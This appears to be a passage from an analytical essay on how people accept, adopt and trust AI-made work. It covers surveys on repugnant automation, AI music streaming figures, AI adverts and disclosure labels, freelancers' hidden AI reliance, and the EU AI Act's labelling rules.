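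The abstract, which Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces, gives the main results from 23,570 ratings. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was, and 58% with the better and cheaper AI. In 12% of occupations, they rejected automation on principle. The blog also lists some of the most and least repugnant cases, on a scale from 1 to 7:

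| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

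Several of the occupations on the left involve care, as the condolence letter does, and the work of switchboard operators is similar to the dentist's hold message. Athletes don't fit this pattern, because nobody depends on a sprinter for comfort, but Dutton's theory explains them well. Cars have been faster than sprinters for over a century, and people still watch sprinting because they want to see what a human body can do.

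Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance. That is fair for the 28% of occupations that became acceptable when the imaginary AI improved. But 42% still lacked public support at that point, and only 12% were off-limits on principle. For the remaining 30%, about 280 occupations, people weren't persuaded by an AI described as better and cheaper, but didn't find the idea repugnant enough to rule it out. Performance can't be their whole objection. They may have disbelieved the description, worried about unemployment, or had a milder version of the moral objection.

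Concern for livelihoods doesn't seem to explain which jobs people protect. The occupations that met the most resistance tended to pay more, whereas people mainly trying to shield vulnerable workers would probably have protected lower-paid ones. The public also objects far less to AI that assists a human worker. In *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, 94–96% of respondents endorsed this kind of AI.

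Research on moral conviction also finds opposition on principle. In de Mello and colleagues' *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants didn't oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if it proved beneficial. An earlier abstract of the paper reports this pattern for AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI. People who moralised one use tended to moralise the others too. This is compatible with the wide range of scores in Friis and Riley's survey, because some people can be more opposed to AI than others across all uses while nearly everyone minds a robot priest more than a robot filing clerk.

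These convictions were linked to behaviour as well as opinions. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less, and that the conviction came before the behaviour by up to 573 days. This order makes it less likely that people were merely justifying a recent habit, but it doesn't prove that the conviction reduced their use. Something else, such as a general distrust of technology companies, could have caused both.

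Even principled objections may not be permanent. Behavioral Scientist recalls that the UK Musicians' Union banned synthesizers in the 1980s, and that the painter J. M. W. Turner called an early photograph the end of art. Hardly anyone objects to synthesizers or photography now. Dutton expected this kind of change, and thought new tools change what counts as an achievement without making achievement irrelevant. But photographers still choose where to point the camera and musicians still play the synthesizer, so a better comparison for a picture that AI made with almost no human input would be a technology that removed the artist altogether. It is difficult to think of one that audiences came to accept.

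A more basic limit of the survey results is that respondents were judging hypothetical systems. They could reject an AI therapist without facing a three-month wait for a human one, or accept an AI clerk without ever having argued with it about a lost file. Each occupation also received only about 25 ratings on average, so the position of any single job is uncertain. Respondents were also judging what society should allow, which differs from what they would use themselves, since people can buy things they disapprove of.

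The survey also told respondents that the imaginary AI was better than a human, whereas in real life people have to notice this themselves. Customers who knew that Luo and colleagues' sales bot was a bot, for example, thought it less knowledgeable. If knowing that something is AI makes people underrate its performance, they can keep objecting to that performance long after it matches a human's. In a registered trial, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, researchers plan to infer people's opposition from their choices and also ask them about concerns such as accountability and human dignity.

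## Which threshold better predicts adoption?

When people know they are dealing with AI, adoption depends on whether they accept it. Being hard to detect helps only while they don't know. Even then it may not be enough, because most listeners fail to notice AI songs, yet those songs get only a small share of listening.

### A rough model of uptake

Suppose a share *q* of an audience knows or suspects that an item is AI-made. Let *U* be the share of unsuspecting people who use the item, and *K* the share of those who know or suspect. Then

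uptake = (1 − *q*) × *U* + *q* × *K*

In a hypothetical example, let *U* be 60% and *K* be 40%. If a tenth of the audience suspects AI, uptake is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. If nine-tenths suspect it, uptake is 42%.

Making the item harder to detect lowers *q*, and winning people over to AI raises *K*. When *q* is already 0.1, removing all suspicion adds only 2 percentage points to uptake. When *q* is 0.9, raising *K* from 40% to 50% adds 9 points. If a label tells everyone that the item is AI-made, *q* is 1 and uptake equals *K*, however well the item would have passed as human. If *U* and *K* are equal, *q* doesn't affect uptake, so the seller gains nothing by hiding the item's origin.

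An indistinguishable item can have a nonzero *q*, because people who can't tell AI from human work may suspect both. Players in Müller and Choong's voice game mistook 36% of real recordings for fakes. When AI work is indistinguishable, people suspect human work just as much, so both lose some of their audience.

In the model, a vague suspicion has the same effect as certain knowledge, although in Zhu and Molnar's study, recipients who heard that a chatbot might have written an email thought only slightly worse of the sender. The model also covers only people who come across the item. If hardly anyone does, the item will have few users whatever the value of *q*, which matters a great deal for music.

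### Songs that pass unnoticed

Deezer (2025), a French streaming service, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries. Each participant listened to three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and had to say which were AI. Only 3% got all three right.

Listeners did worse than they would have by guessing, although people often cite this result as proof that they can't tell the difference. Someone who tosses a coin for each track gets all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of listeners got all three right. If the tracks were equally hard and people's answers were independent, listeners were right about each track only 31% of the time.

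They may therefore have been consistently wrong about at least one track. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock, and the genuine one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Perhaps most people took the old recording for AI, or the AI tracks for a human band. Deezer's announcement gives no results for individual tracks. A "don't know" option, if the survey had one, would also have lowered the pass rate. Three rock tracks are also a poor sample of music.

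About half of participants (52%) felt uncomfortable that they couldn't tell the difference. Among users of streaming services, 45% wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music and 40% said they would skip it without listening, but 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Since the last two figures add up to 106%, at least 6% of users gave both answers, so these answers are an unreliable guide to behaviour.

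There is better evidence on how often AI music goes unnoticed in daily life. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users in a repeat survey thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data indicate that 57% of people do have some. The two figures may describe different groups, because Ipsos didn't survey only Deezer's customers, and someone with hundreds of saved songs presumably counts toward the 57% if just one is AI-generated. Still, many people seem to have saved AI songs without knowing it, and for them *q* is close to zero.

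### A third of uploads, under 1% of listening

Yet people play very little AI music. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, reports that fully AI-generated tracks are roughly a third of Apple Music's monthly uploads but get less than 0.5% of listening. Both figures come from Oliver Schusser, an Apple Music vice-president, in a Billboard interview that appeared on 22 April, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. TechRadar's *'Every label in the world is delivering AI'* quotes him as saying that "more than a third" of what Apple receives is "100% AI" and that its share is "below 0.5% of usage", which he said was a rounded number.

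TechRadar's summary gives this as 0.5% of users, which is a different claim, since AI music could account for one play in 200 even if most users had played some. Apple gave a less precise figure in an open letter, significantly less than 1% of plays, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*.

Deezer publishes more detail and has done so several times. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports its figures from spring 2026, and *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, from the Hungarian site PCWPlus, reports those from the summer.

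| Deezer's figures | AI share of new uploads | AI share of all streams | Share of AI streams that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (Deezer) | 34%, about 50,000 tracks a day | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| Spring 2026 (Michigan Public) | About 44% | Under 3% | A majority |
| Summer 2026 (PCWPlus) | Over half on the busiest days, about 90,000 tracks a day | 1–3% | Up to 85% (during 2025) |

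Fraudulent streams are faked, typically by bots that play a song over and over. If the highest fraud estimates are right, genuine listening to AI music made up about 0.15% of all streams in November 2025 and between 0.15% and 0.45% by the summer of 2026. The 2026 range is rough because it relies on the 2025 fraud rate. The number of AI tracks arriving each day rose by about 80% between the two dates, but genuine listening may hardly have grown.

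### Why so few people play it

It is tempting to conclude that listeners have heard AI music and rejected it, but several other explanations fit the same numbers.

Part of the gap arises because Apple's third is a share of new uploads, while its 0.5% is a share of all listening, including decades of older songs. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of all plays go to songs uploaded in the past year. If AI made a third of those songs and they were as popular as the rest, they would get about 3% of plays. Even 3% is a high estimate, because most new songs by unknown people get very few plays, whether or not AI made them. A fair comparison would be between an AI song and a song that an equally unknown human uploaded in the same week, but the figures from Apple and Deezer don't include that comparison.

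Many of the uploads may never have been meant for listeners. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of all streams, which Michigan Public calls a pro rata model. Anyone who can generate thousands of songs and fake a few plays of each can collect money that would otherwise go to musicians. Deezer thinks this is the main reason people upload fully AI-generated tracks, and it withholds royalties from streams it identifies as fake. Songs uploaded for this purpose are poor evidence of what people like.

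The platforms also keep AI music away from listeners. Deezer excludes all fully AI-generated tracks from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks by October 2026. Spotify has said it will keep AI artists out of its recommendations, according to Barmack. Apple relies heavily on human editors, and it automatically removes an AI song if most of its plays are fake. A song that the platform never recommends can reach listeners only through searches, links and friends, which is hard for any unknown act.

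Promotion also matters because people often follow artists, not just songs. Barmack argues that this makes music a harder market for AI than one where people just want good content. A listener who likes a song by a human singer can go to a concert or read an interview, and may play the next album because of the singer. A song generator can make more songs that sound alike, but it has more trouble giving listeners a person to follow.

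Some AI acts have found an audience anyway. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reports that some of the most-streamed artists on Spotify are AI-generated. According to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*, the AI act Breaking Rust had a cowboy persona and an Instagram page that never mentioned AI. This fits the idea that concealment helps, but nobody knows how its music would have done if labeled as AI.

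If listeners describe their own behaviour accurately, dislike of AI can't explain the gap on its own. Suppose the 40% who said they would skip AI music recognised and skipped every AI track. That would cut listening to AI music by 40%, so without their skipping, Apple's 0.5% would rise only to about 0.8%.

Listeners' dislike of AI music may have a larger effect indirectly, by giving platforms a reason to exclude it. Deezer cites public opinion in support of its policies, and its software can identify AI tracks that its customers can't. AI songs can therefore sound human to nearly every listener and still lose access to them, because the company that controls recommendations can identify the songs and objects to them.

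A platform could separate these explanations by recommending AI songs and new songs by unknown musicians to random groups of users, showing labels to half the users, and counting how many people skip, save and replay each song. Deezer plans to add a switch for hiding AI tracks from search results before the end of 2026, but this will provide weaker evidence. Heavy use would show that many people mind AI tracks, while light use may only mean that people haven't looked through their settings.

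### Adverts that look like AI

Advertising gives a cleaner test, because people see adverts whether or not they asked for them. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied adverts on Taboola's network, which places them on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool for generating images, and viewers didn't learn which adverts used it.

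Advertisers who chose AI may have differed from those who didn't, so the researchers compared "sibling" adverts. These came from the same advertiser, started on the same day in the same campaign and led to the same web page, but some had AI images and others had human-made ones. This left 4,633 adverts from 202 advertisers. The researchers then paid five online workers per image to rate how likely it was to be AI-made.

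The raters were not very good at telling AI images from human-made ones. Based on average ratings, they judged 41% of the AI images and 25% of the human-made ones to be likely or definitely AI. That is a d′ of about 0.45, and it would be lower for a single rater, since averaging five opinions reduces random error.

The percentage of times that viewers clicked on an advert they were shown was:

| | Didn't look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
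|---|---|---|
| **AI image** | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| **Human-made image** | 0.67% | 0.55% |

The adverts that performed best had AI images that didn't look like AI. Overall, though, AI and human-made images performed about equally when the researchers compared sibling adverts. The odds of a click were an estimated 4% lower for AI images, with a 95% interval from roughly 13% lower to 6% higher. That interval rules out a very large drop in clicks for AI images but is too wide to establish that the two were equivalent.

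A further analysis found two opposite effects that offset each other in the average. Raters scored images from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI). An AI image with a score of 0 had about 33% higher odds of a click than a comparable human-made image. This advantage shrank as the AI image looked more artificial, and it disappeared at a score of about 0.55, just past "not sure". The average AI image scored 0.49, close to that point.

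Exner and colleagues' interpretation, that viewers react against content they sense is AI-made, can't fully explain the fall in clicks. Viewers didn't know the true source of any image, so if suspicion alone put them off, a human-made picture that looked equally artificial should have lost just as many clicks. After the researchers controlled for other features, looking like AI reduced clicks much less for human-made images, and that reduction could have been due to chance. Perhaps the AI images that raters spotted also had flaws that would put people off in any picture, such as mangled objects.

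The study therefore suggests that AI images can do as well as human ones without being indistinguishable from them, since raters spotted many of the AI images. Those that passed as human did best, though, and passing depended on more than realism. Raters associated large faces and attractive pictures with human designers, although the AI tool produced more of both, and they correctly associated strong colours with AI.

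Clicks are also only an indirect measure of sales. In campaigns aimed at purchases, the researchers found no significant difference in how many of the people who clicked went on to buy. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2, now a very old model. *AI in disguise*, a later presentation of the work by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, reports that images from newer models still vary in how artificial they look.

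### What a label does to the clicks

Taboola's data come from a market where people weren't told whether AI had made an advert. Researchers at New York University and Emory University tested the effect of telling them. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, they compared adverts by human experts, human adverts modified by AI, and adverts made entirely by AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) reports that the fully AI-made adverts got up to 19% more clicks than the experts' adverts, while AI modification brought no significant improvement. Telling people about the AI cut clicks by 31.5%.

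The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* adds that the field study ran on Google's advertising network and that the 31.5% fall is relative to unlabelled human adverts. If so, for every 100 clicks on a human advert, the AI advert got 119 without a label and 68.5 with one. These figures fit the uptake model, with 119 as *U* and 68.5 as *K*. The AI advert beats the human one as long as

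119 − 50.5 × *q* > 100, or in other words *q* < 0.38.

An advertiser would then gain from AI as long as fewer than about 38% of viewers knew or suspected that the advert was made with it. If the fall is instead relative to the unlabelled AI advert, as NYU Stern's wording suggests, the labelled advert gets about 81.5 clicks and the break-even point is about 51%. Both results are rough, because Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) gives the 19% and the 31.5% as maximums, and the two figures may come from different versions of the adverts. On either reading, a label that everyone noticed would have made AI the worse choice.

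People who work out for themselves that something was made by AI also seem less keen on it. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 people pairs of adverts, one human and one AI, that used persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority. People preferred the AI advert 59.1% of the time. Those who correctly identified it were 21.2 percentage points less likely to choose it, though 29.4% of participants chose it despite knowing its origin.

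That gap is less trustworthy than an effect from a randomly assigned label. Respondents to the AI Art Turing Test tended to attribute pictures they liked to humans, and people may likewise have called adverts AI because they disliked them. If so, the 21.2 points overstate the harm that detection does.

Other live tests also favour AI. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes one, an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Marketers checked the AI's designs before using them, so the result applies to AI with a human choosing the best of its work.

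### Workers who rely on AI less when someone is watching

An audience can only accept or reject AI work if somebody has decided to use AI. By mid-August 2023, about five weeks after the general launch of Taboola's free tool, only 6.25% of advertisers had tried it, although its images did about as well as the advertisers' own. Most of the others probably just hadn't got round to it, but workers may also hold back because of what other people will think.

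In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. They sorted images into categories for $10. For each image, a worker gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change the answer. The best workers could win a second job at double the pay, and a human-resources specialist would rate them for that job.

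Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see about each worker, and told the workers what that would be. For some, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were correct. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist was told to pick whoever would be most accurate in another round of the same AI-assisted task.

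Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Visibility also lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. It led them to spend about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no better, and they didn't become more selective about when to follow the AI. To avoid looking dependent on it, they gave up correct answers and some of their chance of a better-paid job.

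Indistinguishability doesn't explain this, because every worker knew which advice came from the AI. Almog assigned workers to the two groups at random, so their own willingness to use the AI was the same on average. The groups differed only in whether someone else would know. Workers therefore have to consider both their own acceptance of AI and that of whoever judges them.

At the end, Almog also let each worker choose one compliment to appear in the public feedback on their Upwork profile: that they worked hard, were skilled or had confidence in their own judgement. Those who learned that the feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average were more than twice as likely to choose confidence as those in the other group. They seem to have worried more about looking unable to think for themselves than about looking lazy.

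Their fear was reasonable. Almog rehired some of the workers to rate other returning workers, and their pay depended on the future accuracy of the person they were matched with. These raters marked someone down slightly more for taking three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. This need not be prejudice, since a rater could think that of two equally accurate workers, the one who relied less on AI has better judgment. Either way, workers who hide their reliance on AI are responding to a real penalty.

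Telling some workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork didn't stop them from avoiding visible AI help. But the effect was modest, because workers relied on AI only about one-seventh less when their use of it was visible. The effect could be larger in an ordinary office, where bosses rarely promise to judge people on accuracy alone.

Surveys therefore probably understate adoption. Almog cites research by Ling, Kale and Imas, who found that people under-reported their AI use in a university survey because they thought it looked bad.

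### Background, functional, personal and expressive uses

People barely notice background uses such as adverts and hold messages, and the buyer decides whether to use AI. A dentist wants patients to stay on the line, and an advertiser wants clicks. Adoption therefore depends on how good the work is when people aren't told it's AI. AI adverts matched human ones even though raters could identify many of them. Adverts that passed as human got more clicks, but full indistinguishability wasn't necessary. If the law or the platform requires a label that people notice, adoption depends on whether people accept work they know is AI, and AI adverts could lose much of their advantage.

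In functional uses, people want a job done and usually know that a machine is doing it, so adoption depends on whether they accept the machine. The clearest case is the job-interview trial, where 78% of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI. The exception is functional work where the AI serves someone else's interests, as in Luo and colleagues' sales calls. Even useful AI loses some users if using it makes them look bad, as happened with the freelancers.

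AI use in personal messages depends most heavily on staying hidden. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that, in the model, *K* is very low and *q* is close to zero. Senders can therefore adopt AI widely even though recipients strongly object to it. This kind of adoption is also the most fragile, because a small rise in suspicion would damage a condolence letter more than an advert.

Neither threshold neatly predicts the adoption of expressive work, such as stories, pictures and songs. An AI label didn't lower what Abel and Johnson's readers offered to finish a story, but they already had the story in front of them. A listener choosing from millions of songs has usually never heard of the AI act, and AI songs that most people can't identify as AI still get very few plays. A listener's indifference or failure to notice can't help an AI song until something leads the listener to play it.

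## Which threshold better predicts trust?

Social scientists commonly define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to others. People can play a song or click on an advert without relying on it for anything, so adoption figures are a poor guide to trust. When people do rely on AI work, they may be trusting the item (is this article accurate?), the sender (does my friend mean it?) or the channel (can I believe anything on this website?).

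Acceptance better predicts trust in items and senders, because people trust both less when they believe AI was involved, even if they are wrong. Indistinguishability matters more for trust in the channel, because people who can't tell which items are AI-made may start to doubt the human ones too.

### Is the item accurate?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested an AI label on factual writing. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 British adults, from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses, an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in the policy. But they supported the policy about as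 much as the other readers and were no more worried about misinformation online.

Some readers first saw a short note explaining generative AI and mentioning that news media had started to use it. The researchers expected the note to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the damage. Their figures imply a penalty of about 0.24 points for readers who hadn't seen the note and 0.08 for those who had. About half of the people asked in 2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI. That share is probably lower now, so the penalty may have shrunk.

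Other experiments have had mixed results. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Li and Yang put AI labels on AI-generated misinformation and on accurate human writing, and found that the labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility.

Marking down an AI article might be sensible if AI makes more mistakes, so it is useful to know whether labels affect how people judge flaws they could see for themselves. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. For example, one commenter argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal over the years, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either one kind of label throughout or no labels. They rated how logical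 each comment was and later how much they trusted the commenter, both out of 5.

| Label on the comments | How logical the flawed comments seemed | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

People had written all the comments with AI's help, but the labels varied. Sound comments scored about 3.8 under every label. Readers who believed that a human had written the comments were much worse at telling bad arguments from good ones, and they trusted the commenter most. They also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked less carefully.

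The human label accounted for most of the gap, since the AI label made little difference compared with no label. Neef and colleagues found something similar for pictures. With flawed arguments, though, the extra credit for human work was a mistake. The labels hardly affected three AI models that rated the same comments.

Labels also seem to change how people look at an item. In a small brain-recording experiment, Mitrevska and colleagues found no clear difference between brain responses to AI and real faces, although most people could recognise the AI faces. Any label drew early attention, and participants looked at labelled faces in more, shorter glances. True origin still had some effect, since glances at AI faces were shorter whatever the label. A signal associated with emotional engagement did not change. The study measured attention and evaluation, not trust.

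That last result may depend on the expression. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Eiserbeck and colleagues showed people real photographs and said that some were AI-generated. A smile that viewers believed was AI-generated lost much of its usual early emotional effect, but an angry face did not. Perhaps a smile's effect depends more than a scowl's on viewers believing that a sincere person is behind it.

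### Is the sender sincere?

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust in people and firms. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that more than 5,000 people took part and that trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

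Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. The abstract of *The transparency dilemma* reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when the audience already knew that AI was involved. Trust also fell, though by less, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

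To find out why, Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), analysed written interviews and then ran an experiment with an imagined scenario. They conclude that people first see AI use as a departure from normal practice, then as a sign of weaker commitment, and then as inauthentic. For example, if a human-resources manager uses ChatGPT to shortlist candidates, her colleagues may feel that she has avoided the judgment they relied on her for. The researchers randomly varied disclosure, not these beliefs, so the evidence that disclosure strengthens all three beliefs is stronger than the evidence that they occur in that order.

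The failure of softer wording conflicts with an experiment on news by Altay and Gilardi (2024). *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, reports that most readers of a headline labelled as AI-generated assumed that AI had done everything, and that the penalty disappeared when they learned that AI had only helped with drafting or clarity. The two results may differ because people were trusting different things. Using AI to tidy a headline's wording doesn't make it less true, but a professor who delegates part of the grading may seem less devoted to the students.

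Readers also care why a news organisation uses AI. *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,171 people in which AI-generated news images lowered trust in the organisation compared with real photographs, no matter how the organisation disclosed them. But readers reacted better when it said it was protecting victims' privacy than when it said it was saving money.

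### Disclosing or being found out

Admitting to AI use lowers trust, but Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed by somebody else lowers it more. Long and colleagues tested the timing of disclosure with 1,500 Americans in December 2024. They used four real posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency, on topics such as strep throat and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all four without AI, so any effect came from what readers believed.

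Readers who learned at the start that AI had generated the posts found them less credible and retained 17% less of the information. Readers who learned this only after seeing all four posts had already absorbed the information, but thought the CDC less trustworthy and less transparent than readers who knew from the start. Readers who were told nothing about AI did not suspect that it had generated the posts.

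This gives the sender a reason to hide AI use and risk exposure. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as honest disclosure does, hiding loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. AI work that is harder to recognise lowers that chance, so indistinguishability makes hiding more tempting without making anybody mind AI use less. A friend who asks a chatbot to write a condolence letter may reasonably expect to get away with it, but being found out will damage trust more than disclosure would have.

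### Can anything here be believed?

In a 2019 Airbnb experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found a pattern they called the Replicant Effect. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, readers trusted profiles about equally when all were labelled as AI or all as human, but trusted the AI-labelled profiles less when they saw both kinds together. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists online chats, dating and email as other settings where suspicion of AI lowers trust.

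A simple calculation shows how the doubt can spread to people who have never used AI. Suppose that readers would give a profile 80 out of 100 for trust if they knew that its owner had written it, and 50 if they knew that AI had. If AI wrote 30% of the profiles and readers can't tell which, a sensible reader will give every profile

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71.

Hosts who wrote their own profiles lose 9 points of trust, while hosts who used AI score 21 points higher than they would if readers recognised the AI writing. The honest hosts would keep their score of 80 if readers could tell the profiles apart. If readers were indifferent to AI, every profile would score 80. So human work loses trust in this way only when people can't tell it from AI work and also mind the use of AI.

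Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, found this kind of doubt about a genuine photograph. They showed 2,870 British adults the same real article about protests in California, from the news site The Conversation, with either the original agency photo, credited or uncredited, or a closely matched AI version, labelled or unlabelled. Of those who saw the uncredited real photo, 47.2% thought it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the unlabelled AI picture. Across these two groups, readers were right about 49% of the time. If the groups were similar in size, that accuracy would pass an equivalence test against chance with a margin of five percentage points.

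Replacing the photo had no detectable effect on the share of readers who asked for the site's newsletter, which was between 36.5% and 39.3% in all four groups. Readers' beliefs about the photo were a much better predictor. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and thought worse of the outlet, even when the photo was real.

That gap alone doesn't prove that the belief caused the reaction. The researchers asked about the picture after the newsletter decision, and readers who disliked the article may have been more likely to call its picture fake. So they also looked at only the changes in belief that the labels caused. The AI label raised the share of readers who thought the AI picture was AI-generated by about 6 points, and the photo credit lowered the share who thought the real picture was AI-generated by about 4 points. In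 this analysis, believing a picture was AI-generated still lowered the outlet's perceived quality, but the result for the newsletter was too imprecise to be useful. The evidence that this belief affects readers is therefore stronger for trust than for demand.

Suspicion seems to be patchier outside experiments. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia used a language model to score 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026. Only 4.4% alleged that AI had written the book. The rate was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and no more than 5.7% in any of the other seven categories. With so few reviews, the true rate for books about generative AI could easily be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

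Some reviewers gave evidence that a book was AI-generated, for instance that the author didn't exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, so a dull human writer can face the same accusation as someone who pasted in a chatbot's answers. But some of the suspicion is probably justified, since books about AI may contain more AI text and their readers may be better at recognising it.

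Star ratings can hide accusations of AI authorship from shoppers. The book that drew the most had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews alleged that AI wrote it. Dibia collected the critical reviews that Amazon displays most prominently, so the percentages describe the complaints shoppers are likely to see, not the opinions of all buyers.

### What labelling rules change

Labelling rules are meant to let people know which items are AI-made without guessing. If everyone knows, honest human writers no longer lose trust because of AI-made items, and trust in those items depends on whether people accept AI. This works only if people take in the labels. Even with a label under Adena and colleagues' AI picture, only 51.6% of readers identified it as AI-generated.

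In the European Union, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists three main duties, and a legal briefing, Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, adds a fourth:

- Chatbots and other interactive systems must tell users that they are dealing with AI.
- Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.
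- AI-generated or AI-altered content must carry marks that software can read.
- Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest must disclose its origin.

The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or, for companies, 3% of global yearly turnover if that is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

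The EU amended the Act just before these rules took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gave generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rule on machine-readable marks. That extension has now expired. Companies don't have to mark content that was already circulating before August, although Cobalt notes that the Commission recommends it where technically feasible.

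The machine-readable marks on an ordinary AI-made advert or novel let platforms detect its origin and decide whether to tell the audience. The law does not require a visible label on a condolence letter written by a chatbot, because the letter is neither a deepfake nor about a matter of public interest. Recipients therefore have to guess whether AI wrote the kinds of messages where they most object to its use.

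In August 2026, Barmack reports, Apple Music announced a "Made With AI" label and told content providers to identify any track in which generative AI created a material part of the song. Spotify has said it will label AI artists and keep them out of its recommendations. Because Apple's label applies to tracks and Spotify's to artists, a human singer with one partly generated song might get a label on Apple Music and none on Spotify. If listeners assume that AI made the entire song, as Altay and Gilardi's readers did with headlines, Apple's label could make them trust that singer less than the facts justify.

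### What happens to items without a label

When some items carry a label, people may draw conclusions from its absence on others. Mitrevska and colleagues describe this as an implied truth effect. Researchers found that when only some items carried a credibility warning, the others gained credibility, even after participants had heard how the labelling worked.

Suppose that, in the profile example, 24 of the 30 AI-written profiles in every hundred are now labelled. Of the 76 without a label, only 6 are by AI, so a sensible reader would give each unlabelled profile about 78 points instead of 71. Hosts who wrote their own profiles recover most of the trust they had lost. But the 6 hosts who hid their use of AI also get 78, while the 24 who admitted it get 50. A host therefore gains more by hiding AI use when more of the other AI-written profiles are labelled.

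The evidence that unlabelled items benefit when others are labelled is mixed. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites research in which unlabelled misinformation got no such boost. In Nahar and colleagues' study, readers who saw no labels trusted the commenters least, but the experiment couldn't test for such a boost because nobody saw labelled and unlabelled comments together.

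Wu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when creators disclose. In the model, viewers discount content labelled as AI-made, and the platform detects some of the AI work that creators try to hide. Detection brings a penalty from the platform and a further loss of viewers' trust. Let *f* be the share of earnings that a creator loses to an honest label, β the chance of detection and *L* the total share lost when caught. In this simplified version of the trade-off, disclosing pays when

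*f* < β × *L*.

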